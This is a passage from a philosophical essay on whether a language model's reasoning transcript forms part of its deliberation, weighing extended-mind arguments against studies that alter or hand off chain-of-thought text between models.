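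Other writers apply the extended-mind thesis to agents, which are models connected to tools and external memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as moving cognition from the model to the system. The paper adds that hardly anyone has tested the idea, because all the evidence about internal representations and mechanisms comes from models studied on their own.

### Connected to the process, or part of it?

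In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that being coupled to a cognitive system doesn't make something part of that system. They call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they open their reply to Clark with a joke about it: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" Clark's answer, they suggest, would be that it was coupled to a mathematician. A nerve's release of a chemical signal makes a muscle contract, but the release isn't part of the contraction. In the same way, a transcript could affect every pass without being part of the thinking.

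Adams and Aizawa hold that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on its own nature. They propose that cognition must involve "non-derived" content, which is content whose meaning does not come from social convention. The word "dog" means dog by a convention among English speakers, but nobody agreed on what a particular pattern of firing neurons should mean. By this standard, the written "27" has only derived content.

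Much of this is compatible with the loop view, on which deliberation needs a store of alternatives and the transcript is that store in this case. The view doesn't require that the text thinks, or that everything the network responds to belongs to the deliberation. Keeping track of the attempts is part of what makes the process a search for 24, whereas a nerve plays no such part in a contraction, which consists of something the muscle does.

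The demand for non-derived content does not clearly exclude the loop either. Adams and Aizawa leave open how much of a cognitive process must have such content, and rule out only processes that have none. If the network's activations have non-derived content, the whole process includes some. And if a model used its text as a private code, that meaning would come from how the model used the text rather than from human convention.

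Their second argument is that brains process information differently from notebooks and other tools, so a science of brains and tools together would have no subject of its own. Clark rejects their case in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), arguing that it works only with implausible additional claims. The second argument is also weaker for a language model than for Otto, because Otto has to see the page and read it, while a model turns its own text and the user's question into vectors in the same way and processes both with the same layers. A model also has no skull to mark where the system ends, so whether the transcript counts as inside or outside the model depends on how one chooses to divide up the software.

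### The text as scratch paper

Another objection is that the thinking happens in the network, although the text affects the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat reasoning as a path through the model's internal states and not assume that the written text shows it faithfully. On this view, the important events in the 24 puzzle happen inside the forward passes. The model detects that 27 is too high in one pass and finds the step of taking 1 from 7 in another, and the text only records the results.

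Each evaluation happens inside a single pass, but that doesn't rule out deliberation by the loop as a whole. When people work out 17 × 24, each step is automatic too, yet the whole calculation is Type 2 processing. One pass can compare 27 with 24, but comparing two ways of making 24 takes several passes, and the text carries that comparison from one to the next.

The objection succeeds when the network has already determined the answer before it writes out the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found cases in which DeepSeek-R1 seemed to have high confidence in its answer before it started to discuss the options. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also describes a study, co-written by Weiyan Shi, in which models did almost as well with half of their reasoning removed. That could mean the reasoning text didn't affect the answers, or only that it was repetitive.

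According to *The Library Theorem* (2026), a model and its indexed external memory form an extended cognitive system only if the model actually uses the memory. If the model can answer from its weights and doesn't use the index, the thinking doesn't extend beyond the model. The same should hold for a transcript, so whether a model and its transcript form one deliberating system has to be tested case by case.

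### Does every loop deliberate?

All text that a language model generates feeds back into it. If feedback were enough for deliberation, a model would deliberate when it copied out a recipe. Kirchhoff raises a similar worry in *Extended cognition and constitution*, that far too many things may count as cognitive under the parity principle.

This kind of deliberation requires feedback, but feedback is not enough. A person copying a recipe, for example, uses feedback but doesn't weigh alternatives. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, offers a way to distinguish deliberation from feedback alone. Brooks held that most intelligent behaviour needs no concepts or reasoning because the surroundings can guide it from moment to moment.

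Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined and gives a jigsaw puzzle as one example. A player can see from a piece and the gap whether it fits, and a correct placement never gets in the way of another. If five pieces look possible, the player can try one in the gap and see what is wrong with it. The player doesn't need to think ahead because the puzzle has no traps or dead ends. When a task does have them, a creature has to represent alternative courses of action to find out which to avoid.

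In longhand addition, as in a jigsaw, no correct step leads to a dead end. The model's first step in the 24 puzzle, 8 + 8 = 16, is correct arithmetic, but it leads to a dead end because no combination of 16, 4 and 7 makes 24.

Even if the model escapes the dead end by trial and error, it gets less help from its surroundings than a jigsaw player does. A jigsaw piece that doesn't fit won't go in, but a model can write down a bad attempt, and nothing in the text shows that it has failed until a pass works out the total and compares it with 24. The system has to work out the consequences of its own proposals, and this is a reasonable place to say that guidance by the surroundings ends and deliberation begins. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets some of that feedback from outside, so it is closer to the jigsaw player.

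It is also unclear how much the system includes. If a user suggests dividing one 8 by the other, the suggestion enters the transcript like any other text. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes speed as a test for an agent's external memory. A store inside the agent's process responds in about 100 microseconds, fast enough to serve as working memory if the loop is set up to use it. A store reached over a network takes about 100 milliseconds and works more like an outside service. Speed can't be the whole test, since a Tetris player's button press takes longer than that. What the store contributes seems more important. A user's hint contributes a proposal, as a colleague's would, so it may be most accurate to say that the user and the model deliberated together.

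### Editing the transcript midway

If the transcript holds the state of a deliberation, changing it should change what follows. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) stopped nine open reasoning models at five points in their reasoning, altered the text in one of seven ways and let the models continue. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved before. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer.

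The models nearly always recovered from the inserted text. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. (The number is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model wrote that this was "not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, it wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number.

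This shows that the passes evaluate the text and don't simply follow it, which gives some support to the scratch-paper view. But the models recovered by writing more, sometimes much more. Recovery was also easy because the problems selected were ones the models could already solve, and most interventions changed only the latest step, leaving the question and the earlier reasoning intact.

In one intervention, an AI model paraphrased all the reasoning so far, changing only the style but removing many expressions of doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident manner. The share of sentences that expressed doubt fell to 7.6%, from about 15% in ordinary reasoning, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding the word "Wait" after an intervention had the opposite effect, raising the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the researchers had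 inserted unrelated reasoning early in a logic problem. So the text affects whether a model checks its work, as well as supplying the results it checks.

Longer distractions did more harm. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) inserted the first fifth of a model's reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could reliably solve, the models then reached the right answer only 74.9% of the time on average. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, recovered in 98.4% of cases, but AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 when undisturbed, recovered in only 33.4%. For some models, the transcript can evidently influence the answer more than the question does.

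### Handing the reasoning to another model

Having a second model continue the transcript is a stricter test of what the text contains. The second model computes its own keys and values from the words, so any partial results that the first model did not write down are lost.

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 mathematics problems to test whether a smaller model could continue solutions started by Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 70B. Alone, Gemma solved 68.1% of the problems and Llama solved 60.8%. The smaller model took over at one of three points in a solution, which the researchers set using token probabilities.

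| First model, then second | Second model alone | Early handover | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, Gemma 1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4B, Llama 8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 70B, Llama 8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 70B, Gemma 1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

The second model did better the more of the solution it received, although Llama 8B did worse after an early handover than it did alone. The figures don't clearly support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that models continue reasoning from their own family more reliably. After a late handover from Llama 70B, Gemma 1B gained 5.7 points over its score alone, while Llama 8B gained only 2.3.

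A late handover may also succeed because the answer is already in the text. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this by dividing the reasoning of three stronger models into ten parts and giving four weaker models more and more of it. The weaker model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first.

With the complete text, the weaker models almost matched the stronger ones. The average gap on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 0.17 percentage points, although the weaker models had scored only 16–46% on their own and the stronger ones 70–84%. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, they were mostly copying. In 94.5% of the cases where a weaker model came to answer correctly, it did so only after the answer had appeared in the text.

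When the models could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the text contained the answer. Some of these answers may have been to problems that the weaker model could solve unaided. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 partial texts that didn't contain the answer but let a model solve a problem it had failed without help. About half of them supplied a useful approach, such as a way to split the problem into cases, and about half supplied intermediate results. This is good evidence that partial reasoning holds, in words, a state that a different network can use.

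The text can't make up for everything a model lacks. Li and Goyal gave each of ten models part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems which that model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings, because they didn't restrict their main test to problems so hard for the weaker models.

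von Recum and colleagues also swapped models, 30% of the way through the reasoning and after one of their interventions. When QwQ-32B took over, it reached the right answer on 97–99% of problems, whichever of three models had started. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached it on 65–68%. The quality of the remaining steps depended much more on the model that continued than on the one that began.

The handovers fit the loop view, since progress is stored in the text and a model's weights determine whether it can use that progress. They don't refute Wang, who could say that the text merely puts the second network into a useful internal state. They also don't show that the models compared alternatives, because none of these experiments tracked which options a model had considered and rejected.

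A more direct test would be to change the recorded outcome of one option in a transcript and see whether the model chose differently. It would work best with options whose outcomes take too many steps to work out in a single pass, such as long lists of room swaps. If the choice followed the recorded outcomes, the model's comparison of the options would depend on both the transcript and the passes that read it.
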